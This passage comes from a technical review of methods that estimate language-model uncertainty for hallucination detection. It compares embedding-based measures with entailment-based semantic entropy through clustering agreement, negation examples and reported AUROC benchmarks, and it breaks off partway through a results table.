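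The *SINdex* paper gives an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three mean Earth ("It is Earth", "The answer is Earth" and "I think it could be Earth"), two mean Saturn ("The answer is Saturn" and "It is not Earth, it's Saturn"), and one is "Mars". Embedding clustering produced these three groups, while entailment clustering produced five, with only one pair of answers grouped together. The discrete semantic entropy is 1.01 for the three correct groups and 1.56 for the five groups, and the maximum for six answers is 1.79.

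According to the paper, the Saturn answers fail because "The answer is Saturn" does not explicitly deny that the answer is Earth. But the question has only one correct answer, so naming Saturn rules out Earth. Unlike the mitochondria pair, this looks like a real error by the entailment model.

Examples like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. A similarity of 0.893 is good evidence of agreement only if contradictory answers usually score lower, and Grewal and colleagues' table contains no pairs with different meanings to compare. A more informative test would pair each of many answers with two variants, one with the same meaning and one with a changed fact, and measure how often the encoder places the same-meaning variant closer to the original.

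The planet example includes wrong answers, and the encoder kept the three planets apart. But the example leaves out harder cases such as "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" and "It is not Saturn, it's Earth", which contain the same words but give opposite answers.

### Agreement with a human's groups

McCabe and colleagues made a more systematic comparison. They asked GPT-4-turbo to write questions that have several correct short answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A human annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one possible answer, which left 131 questions. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and a human annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

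They compared the annotator's groups with those from several automatic methods. Two methods grouped answers that entailed each other, as judged by either GPT-4o-mini or a fine-tuned DeBERTa model that did not see the question. The others embedded the answers with the BGE encoder and clustered them by cosine distance, using either DBSCAN or HDBSCAN, a hierarchical variant that needs no fixed radius. For DBSCAN, they tried four values of the radius within which answers count as neighbours.

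McCabe and colleagues used three measures of agreement. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs for which the method and the annotator make the same decision, together or apart. With 100 answers, each question has 4,950 pairs. The Fowlkes–Mallows index considers only pairs that at least one of the two groupings puts together:

$$FMI=\frac{a}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)}}$$

Here *a* is the number of pairs that the method and the annotator both group together, *b* the number that only the method groups together, and *c* the number that only the annotator groups together. Normalised mutual information measures how much information one grouping gives about the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (the groupings are identical).

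The table gives the averages, with separate columns for questions where the annotator found several meanings among the answers and questions where they found only one. FMI is the Fowlkes–Mallows index, NMI is normalised mutual information and PA is pairwise agreement.

| Method | PA, several | PA, one | NMI, several | NMI, one | FMI, several | FMI, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
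| Entailment, DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

An entailment method has the best value in five of the six columns, but the margins are small. When the answers had several meanings, DBSCAN with a radius of 0.05 was within 0.02 of GPT-4o-mini on all three measures and had higher normalised mutual information than DeBERTa (0.71 compared with 0.64). On this dataset, embeddings with a well-chosen radius therefore reproduced the human groups about as well as entailment did.

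DBSCAN did much worse with a poor radius, although the Fowlkes–Mallows index partly hides this. Suppose the annotator sorts ten answers into groups of eight, one and one, and a method puts all ten together. The method hasn't separated any meanings, so its normalised mutual information is 0 and its pairwise agreement is 28/45, or 0.62. Its Fowlkes–Mallows index is still 0.79, because most pairs do belong together. DBSCAN had the same index at a radius of 0.15, but its normalised mutual information was only 0.27, so it was probably merging many answers with different meanings.

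The columns for questions with one meaning are harder to interpret. All the answers to such a question belong in one group, and a larger radius should only make it easier for DBSCAN to put them there. Yet pairwise agreement falls from 0.80 to 0.76 between the two largest radii, and normalised mutual information falls from 0.65 to 0.25 over the whole range. The treatment of outliers, which DBSCAN leaves outside every group, may explain this. Until that is clear, the columns for questions with several meanings are better evidence.

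The comparison has other limits. It relies on one annotator's judgment of meaning and on answers from one model, which also served as one of the entailment judges. The best radius could be found only by comparing the clusters with the human groups. McCabe and colleagues chose DeBERTa for their main experiments because it performed about as well as GPT-4o-mini and cost less. They also object in principle to clustering by embeddings, because it uses similarity as a stand-in for equivalence.

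A method that agrees less with a human about which answers are equivalent could still estimate entropy more accurately. McCabe and colleagues note that separating equivalent answers raises the entropy estimate, while a small sample tends to lower it. These two errors can partly cancel out.

### Contradictory answers with similar embeddings

Negation is the clearest case in which embeddings can fail to separate different meanings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the sentence encoder SONAR and a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" produces a near-paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. No distance threshold could group the paraphrases here and also separate the contradictory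 sentences.

This is again a single, hand-picked example, but unlike the pairs from Grewal and colleagues, it compares a harmless change with a harmful one. Similarities like these would have a large effect on a spread measure. Suppose five of ten sampled answers make a claim in identical words, the other five deny it in identical words, and the similarity between the two sides is 0.98. Semantic Embedding Uncertainty would be 25/45 × 0.02 = 0.011. If the ten answers instead made the same claim in two wordings, five in each, with a similarity of 0.96, the score would be 0.022. The model that contradicts itself would look half as uncertain as the one that only varies its wording. An entailment model that recognised the contradiction would sort the conflicting answers into two groups, giving an entropy of 0.69.

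*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) tested negation with another encoder, GTE-large. The researchers compared a language model's response, the reference answer, a negated version of the reference answer and other sentences. The most similar pair was the model's response and the reference answer, followed by the reference answer and its negation. SONAR, by contrast, placed the negation closest. The researchers conclude that GTE-large does not effectively capture the logical relationship between sentences.

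One likely reason is how similarity is defined. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises a rating scale for mainly reflecting topic and leaving out negation. On this scale, 0 means that two texts are on different topics, 0.4 that they share some details, 0.8 that only unimportant details differ, and 1 that they are completely equivalent. "Saturn is the third planet" and "Saturn is not the third planet" have the same topic and share almost every detail. The scale has no value for contradiction, whereas an entailment model has a separate label for it.

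General tests of encoders give this kind of similarity a lot of weight. The same paper notes that seven of the eight task types in MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings, use similarity between embeddings. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore not enough to show that an encoder can tell an answer from its denial.

How much this matters depends on the questions. Sampled answers to a trivia question usually differ in the name they give, and few contain a negation. Negations are more likely in answers to yes-or-no questions, which make up part of the biomedical dataset BioASQ. The *SINdex* paper suggests that the "yes" and "no" answers in this dataset are easy to separate. That may be true of single words, but an encoder may still fail to separate two long sentences that differ only in the word "not".

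The negation tests also do not show how well encoders handle names, numbers and dates. A different name might be easier to detect than a negation because it replaces a word central to the sentence's topic. The separation of Earth, Saturn and Mars supports this, as does the human comparison by McCabe and colleagues. Answers to a question such as the one about continents differ in meaning mostly because they give different names, and DBSCAN agreed with the annotator on 82% of pairs at its two smallest radii.

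However, continents and planets have distinctive names. Factual errors can be much smaller, such as one wrong digit in a year or a wrong last letter in "KRAS G12D". A fair test would change only that detail and compare how similar the altered version and a paraphrase each are to the original. Agreement averaged over all pairs is a weak substitute, because easy pairs can outnumber difficult ones.

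### Adding the question to the answer

Many methods put the question in front of each answer and embed the two together because, as Raveendran and colleagues note, an answer such as "London" is ambiguous on its own.

The drawback is that every text then contains the same question, which makes all the embeddings more alike. A simplified encoder shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it represents the question and the answer by separate vectors of length 1, multiplies each by its number of words, and adds them. Suppose also that the question vector is at right angles to the answer vectors. For two answers of equal length, the cosine distance becomes

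$$1-\cos{}'=\frac{n_a^2}{n_q^2+n_a^2}\,(1-\cos),$$

where $n_q$ is the number of words in the question, $n_a$ the number in each answer, and cos the similarity of the answers alone.

If two-word answers have a similarity of 0.5, adding an eight-word question to both raises it to 0.97, while adding a four-word question raises it only to 0.90. A distance threshold of 0.05 would therefore merge the answers to the longer question and separate the answers to the shorter one, although the answers disagree equally in both cases.

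For a single question, this kind of shrinkage does not change which of two equally long answers is closer to a third, but an AUROC compares scores across questions. In the example, Semantic Embedding Uncertainty would be 3.4 times as high for the four-word question as for the eight-word one. Part of the score would reflect the question's length, which may have little to do with whether the model is right.

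Real encoders process the question and answer together, so a different answer can also change how they represent the words of the question. The simplified encoder therefore probably exaggerates how much a shared question makes different answers look alike. For the planet question, which has 12 words, it would place "Mars" and "It is Earth" within 0.05 of each other even if the two answers alone had a similarity of 0. The encoder in the SINdex example kept them apart at the same 0.05 threshold.

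Including the question may also be less necessary than it seems, at least for entailment. Kuhn and colleagues included it because a bare name entails nothing, but the DeBERTa model in the human comparison was not given the question and still agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs when the answers had several meanings. For embeddings, the mixed results on medical images described earlier suggest that the best format depends on both the answering model and the length of the answers.

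### The choice of encoder

Encoder errors carry over into any score computed from the Gram matrix of similarities. With a perfect encoder, the nonzero eigenvalues of this matrix are the sizes of the groups of equal meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* proves that a real encoder can shift each eigenvalue by at most

$$\sqrt{M(M-1)}\;\epsilon,$$

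where ε is the largest error in any pair's similarity and *M* is the number of answers. This is a loose guarantee. For ten answers and an error of 0.5, the limit is 4.7, almost half the sample.

The actual shift can be smaller and still matter. Suppose five answers are London and five are Birmingham. If the encoder gives the two cities a similarity of 0, as it ideally would, the eigenvalues are 5 and 5 and the von Neumann entropy is 0.69. At a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 7.5 and 2.5 and the entropy falls to 0.56. At 0.9, they are 9.5 and 0.5, and the entropy is 0.20. If this background similarity were the same for every question, the scores could still rank an even split above complete agreement. The ranking becomes less reliable when the similarity varies between questions.

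The paper addresses this by training a classifier on the eigenvalues, using questions whose answers are labelled for correctness. The classifier can learn that a small second eigenvalue often indicates real disagreement, but it cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has lost. With the SONAR similarities, an even split between a claim and its denial has eigenvalues of 9.9 and 0.1, while an even split between two paraphrases has 9.8 and 0.2. The eigenvalues alone don't show that the first set contains a contradiction.

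Researchers have mostly chosen encoders by comparing the AUROC of the final score, which is only indirect evidence about meaning. The *SINdex* paper tested four encoders on TriviaQA answers from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model. The small MiniLM encoder was the most efficient and had a higher AUROC than GTE-large (the encoder from the bioinformatics test), MPNet and a multilingual version of MiniLM.

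The experiment may have favoured MiniLM in two ways. The paper reports a distance threshold of 0.05 throughout, and a threshold that suits one encoder may not suit another. The correctness labels also came from MiniLM, so the same encoder was used to compare answers with each other and with the reference. The result is therefore only weak evidence that MiniLM recognises meaning better than the larger encoders.

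*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* found little difference between encoders on answers to questions about photographs taken by blind people. It used a trained classifier, so it needed no fixed distance threshold. The AUROC was 0.821 with the six-layer MiniLM encoder, 0.815 with a twelve-layer version and 0.810 with a large encoder based on ModernBERT. The 95% confidence interval for the six-layer result was about ±0.017, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

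The paper uses an external encoder instead of the answering model's hidden states because training does not explicitly optimise hidden states to represent all aspects of an answer's meaning, so equivalent answers can have low similarity and different answers can have high similarity. Cao and colleagues' results are consistent with the second problem, since hidden states from the Gemma models apparently gave even unrelated answers similarities above 0.8. The paper also criticises entailment models, but its examples are the ones from Grewal and colleagues, so they add no independent evidence about how often mutual entailment fails.

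## Benchmark results reported by the authors of the measures

The papers that propose embedding measures compare the AUROC of these measures with that of semantic entropy on answers from open models. The new measure usually scores higher, by a margin that ranges from almost nothing to 0.15. The studies use different models, questions, sampling settings and rules for judging answers correct, so scores are hard to compare across studies.

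The table compares each new measure with semantic entropy. The last column shows whether the difference between the two scores is larger than their reported deviations.

| Measure | Test | Sampled answers, temperature | New measure | Semantic entropy | Reported deviation | Difference larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Embedding Uncertainty | Llama-3.1-8B, NQ Open | 5, 0.5 | 0.52 (not AUROC) | 0.49 (not AUROC) | None | Unknown |
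| SINdex | Llama-2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 10, 1.0 | 0.821 | 0.763 | None | Unknown |
| SINdex | Average of 16 settings | 10, 1.0 | 0.845 | 0.788 | None | Unknown |
| Semantic Volume | Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA | 20, 1.0 | 0.797 | 0.739 | 0.002 and 0.008 | Yes |
| Semantic Volume | Llama-3.2-1B, SQuAD | 20, 1.0 | 0.688 | 0.649 | 0.006 and 0.012 | Yes |
| Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (word overlap) | Llama-3.1-8B, average of 5 datasets | 10, 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.004 for the new measure | Yes |
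| Embedding Semantic Entropy | Average of 20 settings | 10, 1.0 | 0.791 | 0.786 | 0.02 to 0.04 per setting | In none of the 20 |
| Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy | Average of 30 settings | 10, 1.0 | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.02 to 0.04 per setting | In 4 of the 30 |
| Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 10, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.01 to 0.02 | Yes |

A "setting" is one model tested on one dataset. The first row gives a difference between two rates, explained below, because Grewal and colleagues show their AUROC values only in a bar chart.

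The reported deviations measure different things. Li et al. and Nguyen et al. ran their experiments three times, and Karimi et al. ran theirs five times, so their deviations show how much a score changes from run to run, but not how much it depends on which questions are in the test. By a standard approximation, the variation due to the choice of questions is about 0.022 for an AUROC of 0.80 on 400 questions, half of them answered correctly, and about 0.006 on 5,000 questions. The gains for Semantic Volume, measured on 5,000 questions per dataset, are much larger than either kind of variation.

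The deviations for Embedding Semantic Entropy and Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy are about what a sample of 400 questions would produce. But each comparison tests both measures on the same questions, so the difference between them usually varies less than either score does. A gain smaller than the deviation could therefore be real, though small.

### The first comparison, in 2024

Grewal and colleagues tested Semantic Embedding Uncertainty on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ Open (real Google queries) and Flan QA, a set of similar questions from a collection used to train models to follow instructions. The team sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.5, the value Kuhn and colleagues recommended. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3.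 The team used DeBERTa-large to detect entailment for semantic entropy, and Sentence-BERT to produce the embeddings.

The new measure matched or beat semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For NQ Open, Grewal and colleagues also report what happens when a system accepts only answers below an uncertainty threshold. For each measure, they chose the threshold with the largest difference between the hit rate (the share of right answers accepted) and the false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers accepted).

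| Model | Hits, embeddings | False alarms, embeddings | Hits, semantic entropy | False alarms, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7% | 26.1% | 65.4% | 16.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 75.7% | 22.0% | 66.7% | 17.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5% | 32.9% | 55.7% | 22.6% |

Grewal and colleagues take semantic entropy's lower hit rates as a sign that it overestimates uncertainty. However, for any measure, a stricter threshold lowers both the hit rate and the share of wrong answers accepted. If Llama answered 1,000 questions and got half of them right, the system would accept 519 answers with the embedding measure, of which 75% would be right, and 410 with semantic entropy, of which 80% would be right. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

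Comparing the difference between the two rates is fairer. This difference is larger for the embedding measure with all three models, by 0.03 for Llama, 0.04 for Phi and 0.07 for Mistral. If each measure could only accept or reject at its chosen threshold, these margins would correspond to AUROC gains of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04.

Changing the sampling settings may affect scores by more than gains of this size. Nguyen and colleagues varied the settings for their own measure, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B to SQuAD questions. The AUROC was 0.72 with five answers at a temperature of 0.5, as in the 2024 experiments. It rose to 0.79 with ten answers at a temperature of 1, but was 0.72 with ten answers at a temperature of 2.

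### Larger gains from grouping embeddings

*SINdex* reports larger differences. It tests the chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B on 400 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and BioASQ. For each question, the models gave one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1. The first answer was labelled correct if its MiniLM embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the reference answer.

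SINdex had the highest AUROC in all 16 settings. Its lead over semantic entropy ranged from 0.019, for Llama-2-13B on Natural Questions, to 0.094, for Llama-2-7B on the same dataset. The average lead of 0.057 is more than twice the variation expected from a sample of 400 questions, and SINdex would be unlikely to lead in every setting by chance. The use of MiniLM for both the labels and the grouping is a greater concern than chance.

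The method's lead over semantic entropy averages 0.049 on TriviaQA, 0.054 on Natural Questions, 0.070 on SQuAD and 0.056 on BioASQ. The paper suggests that the method does especially well on datasets with short answers, which it lists as the first three. However, the lead on BioASQ, which includes full-sentence answers, is larger than on TriviaQA or Natural Questions.

SINdex can lose its advantage over semantic entropy when a different clustering algorithm is used. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.803. In a test of clustering algorithms, SINdex scored 0.814 with average linkage, the algorithm it normally uses, 0.796 with DBSCAN and 0.726 with OPTICS. The main results report 0.830 for average linkage on the same model and dataset. The paper does not explain this difference of 0.016, which is larger than the 0.011 by which average linkage beat semantic entropy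 in the clustering test.

Karimi and colleagues report the largest gains of all, for Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy. They used 2,000 questions per dataset, 60% for calibration and 40% for testing, and sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.3. They counted an answer as correct if its embedding was similar enough to the reference answer's. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

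| Dataset | Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy | Semantic entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| CoQA | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, the gains were similar for other models: 0.11 for LLaMA-2-7B, and 0.12 for both Falcon-7B and Qwen-7B.

Most of this gain comes from the adjustment for unreliable groups rather than from replacing entailment with embeddings. Before the adjustment, the entropy over embedding groups had an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA, 0.75 on CoQA and 0.76 on Natural Questions, which is 0.01 to 0.04 above semantic entropy. The adjustment added another 0.08 to 0.12.

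Questions whose sampled answers all fall into one group still score zero after the adjustment, so the whole rise from 0.77 to 0.88 on TriviaQA must come from questions with at least two groups.

The semantic entropy scores in this study also look low. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, Karimi and colleagues report 0.73, while *SINdex* reports 0.793 and Sankalpana and colleagues report 0.803. One reason may be the temperature of 0.3, which reduces variation between the sampled answers. Another could be the version of the measure. Karimi and colleagues cite the 2023 paper, and OATML later found that the original formula in that paper worked much worse than the probability-weighted one.

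The reported gains over Kernel Language Entropy, which also relies on an entailment model, are smaller. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy scored 0.872 and Kernel Language Entropy 0.851, each with a deviation of 0.004. The gap was almost the same for Qwen-3-8B (0.869 and 0.848) and Granite-3.1-8B (0.863 and 0.841). A gain of about 0.02 over one entailment-based measure is hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.15 over another, unless the semantic entropy baseline was unusually weak or the choice of model made a large difference.

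### Gains that may not come from embeddings

The Semantic Volume study has the largest test sets. Li and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answer questions from TriviaQA and SQuAD at a temperature of 0, and labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. They kept 2,500 right answers and 2,500 wrong ones from each dataset. They then sampled 20 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and embedded them with an encoder based on Qwen2-1.5B.

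Semantic Volume scored 0.058 higher than semantic entropy on TriviaQA and 0.039 higher on SQuAD. Li and colleagues also tested five other models with up to 14 billion parameters. They found that most methods did slightly worse on answers from larger models but that Semantic Volume still came first. Even without PCA, Semantic Volume beat various other methods, and larger encoders improved it only slightly.

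The same experiment included a simpler measure, the average similarity between sampled answers, which the paper calls Lexical Similarity. On TriviaQA, it performed about as well as semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.733 compared with 0.739 (deviations of 0.004 and 0.008). On SQuAD, it was slightly behind, at 0.624 compared with 0.649.

It is unclear whether this baseline measured word overlap or the similarity of embeddings. Its name suggests word overlap, which one of the papers cited for the method, a 2020 study of machine translation, used. But Li and colleagues also cite Grewal and colleagues, who averaged the cosine similarities of embeddings. If the baseline used embeddings, Semantic Embedding Uncertainty did no better than semantic entropy here, and Semantic Volume's gain came from the determinant and PCA. If it used word overlap, a method that needs no neural network to compare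 answers matched semantic entropy on TriviaQA, and the experiment does not show how much the determinant adds to an average of cosine similarities.

Semantic Volume's lead is larger in accuracy than in AUROC. On TriviaQA, it correctly classified 72.4% of the answers as right or hallucinated, compared with 64.6% for average similarity and 63.8% for semantic entropy. Much of this lead may come from the choice of threshold. Li and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that score above the threshold. It is 0.446 for Semantic Volume, 0.428 for average similarity and 0.376 for semantic entropy. When half the answers are right, accuracy at the best threshold is 0.5 plus half this statistic, which gives 72%, 71% and 69%. The published p-values imply that the three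 statistics come from subsets of different sizes, so this comparison is approximate.

For the test on ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases. On CLAMBER, a set of about 3,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, Semantic Volume correctly classified 58.0% of questions and semantic entropy 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. On 5,000 questions from AmbigQA, the figures were 55.7% and 51.4%. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged questions that are ambiguous with the share of ambiguous questions that are flagged. Semantic Volume scored 69.1 on CLAMBER and 67.6 on AmbigQA, while calling every question ambiguous would have scored 66.7.

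For their main results on Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, Nguyen and colleagues measured the similarity between answers with ROUGE-L rather than embeddings. They tested six models on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, BioASQ and SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, and sampled ten answers per question. They counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference gave an F1 score of at least 50%. The appendix gives a temperature of 10, but this must be an error for the 1.0 in the main text, since the measure already did worse at 2.

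The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets for the three measures that need only text. Average word overlap is the paper's Lexical Similarity baseline.

| Model | Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
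| Gemma-2-2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The gains over discrete semantic entropy were largest for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini, at 0.04. For both models, the new measure's average had a reported deviation of about 0.004. When weighted by token probabilities, the new measure outperformed the weighted version of semantic entropy by similar margins. On AUARC, the advantage was smaller, and the full version of Kernel Language Entropy scored higher than the new measure for Gemma-2-2B (0.64 vs. 0.63) and Mistral-Nemo (0.75 vs. 0.73).

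Nguyen and colleagues also split the questions by number of entailment groups and compared the measures within each subset. On SQuAD answers from Llama-3.1-8B, their measure led by 0.07 overall and did better in every subset, especially those with many groups. This test favours any measure that takes more distinct values. For example, semantic entropy is always zero on the subset with a single group, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

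Most of the gain over average word overlap may come from something other than the formula. Nguyen and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for the scale setting τ, and the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 0.830 and 0.832. At τ = 100, the formula should rank questions almost exactly as average word overlap does, yet average word overlap scores only 0.79 in the table. For Phi-3-mini, the corresponding scores are 0.834 and 0.75. The two calculations must differ in some way that the formulas do not show, perhaps in how they prepare the text.

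### Summaries and translations

Nguyen and colleagues tested their measure on longer outputs by having Phi-3-mini summarise news articles (XSUM), write email subject lines (AESLC), and translate German and French sentences into English (WMT-14). The quality of these outputs is a matter of degree, so they used the prediction rejection ratio instead of AUROC, which needs right-or-wrong labels. The ratio measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs rises as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for rejection in the best possible order.

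The evaluation scored quality in two ways, with ROUGE-L and with BERTScore, which compares the words of the output and the reference by their embeddings. On the summarisation tasks, the new measure reached a rejection ratio of 0.26 with ROUGE-L and 0.64 with BERTScore, while discrete semantic entropy reached 0.14 and 0.37. The gap was smaller on translation, where the new measure reached 0.63 and 0.75 and discrete semantic entropy reached 0.57 and 0.70.

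This experiment also compared word overlap, embeddings and entailment scores as the similarity function in the same formula. The embeddings came from a version of Qwen2-7B that ranked first on the MTEB benchmark, and the entailment scores came from the same DeBERTa model that grouped answers for semantic entropy.

| Task and quality score | Word overlap | Embeddings | Entailment scores | Discrete semantic entropy |
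|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-L | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Summarisation, BERTScore | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Translation, ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Translation, BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Embeddings never did better than word overlap, and on summarisation they did worse by a margin larger than the deviations, which were 0.01 to 0.02. They did about as well as entailment scores on summarisation and slightly better on translation. All three similarity functions beat discrete semantic entropy. For long outputs, the main benefit therefore seems to come from using degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing groups, and an entailment model can also provide degrees of similarity.

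Karimi and colleagues report another summarisation result, using Llama-3-8B on SamSum, a collection of written dialogues with summaries. Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy had an AUROC of 0.807 and Kernel Language Entropy had 0.798, both with a deviation of 0.005. The difference of 0.009 is probably not due to chance (p = 0.018 in a paired significance test), but it is less than half the difference of 0.021 they found on TriviaQA.

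### Near ties in two studies from 2026

Two recent studies replace entailment with embeddings and find that this makes hardly any difference. Raveendran and colleagues tested Embedding Semantic Entropy on Falcon-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. Sankalpana and colleagues tested Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy on the same models except Gemma-7B, plus the base version of Falcon-7B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Both groups used TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, SVAMP and BioASQ, and sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. They labelled an answer generated at a temperature of 0.1 by comparing it with the reference answer, but neither paper states the exact rule.

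Embedding Semantic Entropy had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of its 20 settings. It beat semantic entropy in 16, but the average gain was only 0.005. The largest gain was 0.023, for Gemma-7B on SQuAD, where both deviations were 0.03. These wins suggest a small real advantage, though the settings are not independent because they reuse the same datasets. The advantage may also come from tuning the method's two limits for each setting. The average AUARC was 0.545 for Embedding Semantic Entropy and 0.541 for semantic entropy.

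Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy and semantic entropy each did better in 15 of the 30 settings in the other study. Their average AUROCs were 0.793 and 0.792, respectively, and their average AUARCs were 0.553 and 0.552. Only four differences in AUROC were larger than the reported deviations. Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy scored 0.031 higher than semantic entropy for Falcon-7B on Natural Questions, and 0.022 to 0.035 lower in three settings on SVAMP.

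The two papers do not provide independent evidence, because they share three researchers and much of their data. Their results for semantic entropy and the other baselines are identical to three decimal places for Falcon-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, however, semantic entropy scores 0.787 in Raveendran and colleagues' paper, 0.771 in Sankalpana and colleagues' paper, and 0.763 in *SINdex*. The choice between these baselines would change a method's apparent gain by up to 0.024, more than any gain that Raveendran and colleagues report.

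Arithmetic is the clearest weakness of the embedding methods. On the arithmetic problems in SVAMP, Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy did worse than semantic entropy with all six models, by 0.025 on average, and Embedding Semantic Entropy did worse with three of four models. Answers to these problems are mostly numbers, and different numbers given in answer to the same question may have very similar embeddings. On the other datasets, Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy did better than semantic entropy in 15 of 24 comparisons. Its average gain was 0.014 on Natural Questions, 0.011 on SQuAD and 0.008 on TriviaQA, and the two measures were almost even on BioASQ.

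The comparison with Kernel Language Entropy is more direct because the two measures differ only in how they compute similarities between answers. Embeddings did better in 24 of the 30 settings. They raised AUROC by 0.050 to 0.100 on SQuAD and by 0.032 to 0.060 on BioASQ. These gains exceed the reported deviations. On SVAMP, embeddings lowered AUROC by 0.011 to 0.045 for five models and made no difference for the sixth.

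The large gains on SQuAD mostly offset a weakness of Kernel Language Entropy, which scored 0.042 to 0.076 below semantic entropy on that dataset. The weight its graph gives to neutral pairs may make different answers look too similar. The gains also depend on the narrow bandwidth of 0.1 that Sankalpana and colleagues chose. Embeddings lead by an average of 0.027 over all 30 settings at that bandwidth, but by only about 0.003 at 0.2.

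## Evaluations by other researchers and in other settings

People who propose a measure have an interest in its success, so tests by other researchers are a useful check. Many of these tests come from papers that propose a rival method and include embedding measures only as baselines. In these papers, comparisons between two baselines are more trustworthy than comparisons with the new method, because the researchers have little reason to favor one baseline over another. Broad evaluations of existing methods mostly avoid this conflict of interest, but some of them do not test sentence embeddings.

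### Audio, images and mixed questions

In October 2026, Ghinassi and colleagues tested radial dispersion and Semantic Volume on omnimodal models, which accept text, images, audio and video. They used both measures as baselines for another method, which embeds the steps of a model's written reasoning and measures how close the steps are to each other and to the images or recordings in the question.

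The questions came from UNO-Bench, which has 1,000 questions about audio, 1,480 about images or video, and 1,250 that combine sound and vision. Of the combined questions, 1,000 are multiple-choice and 250 are open-ended. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and an open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, answered each question several times, and the main comparison used six answers per question. A 3-billion-parameter encoder embedded the answers. For discrete semantic entropy, a language model (Qwen3.5-9B) rather than an entailment model grouped the answers by meaning. A simpler score, self-consistency, is the share of answers in the largest of these groups.

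The table gives the AUROC for each type of question. Ghinassi and colleagues report semantic entropy only for Gemini.

| Model and measure | Audio | Images and video | Mixed, multiple-choice | Mixed, open-ended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, radial dispersion | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.543 | 0.589 | 0.604 |
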